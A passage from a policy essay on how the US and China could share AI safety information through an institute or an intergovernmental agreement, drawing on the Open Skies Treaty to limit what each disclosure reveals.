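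But the institute would face the same export and data rules when it sent anything abroad, and its senior researchers may also need travel approval. Foreign companies would worry that anything they shared would reach the Chinese state. The chief scientist would lose the direct conversations in which engineers often work out what went wrong. An institute is therefore better suited to comparing tests than to urgent warnings or joint programming.

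#### An agreement between governments

Only an agreement between the two governments could deal with several Chinese permissions and the American ones together. It could list the safety information that companies may exchange, set a deadline for officials to object, and name one office in each country to handle requests. Chinese officials already consider the country's international commitments when they review a technology licence, so an agreement would give them a formal reason to approve it.

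*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much more ambitious agreement that includes secure communication channels between senior officials, exchanges of information, joint tests of methods for verifying how countries use AI chips, and shared research infrastructure. A safety consortium would not need most of these steps and could start with the communication channels and information exchanges. The two governments have already announced an incident channel but have not explained how it will work.

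An agreement could also limit how much each disclosure reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so observers could see large military movements but not every detail. An AI agreement could similarly let companies share a failure's type, severity and test score while leaving out working attacks and training code.

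Such an agreement would make permission harder to withdraw, but not impossible. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. A consortium should therefore make sure the remaining members can continue working if either government suspends the exchange. For example, it could give each member its own copy of the shared test software and avoid safety checks that depend on a single country's data.
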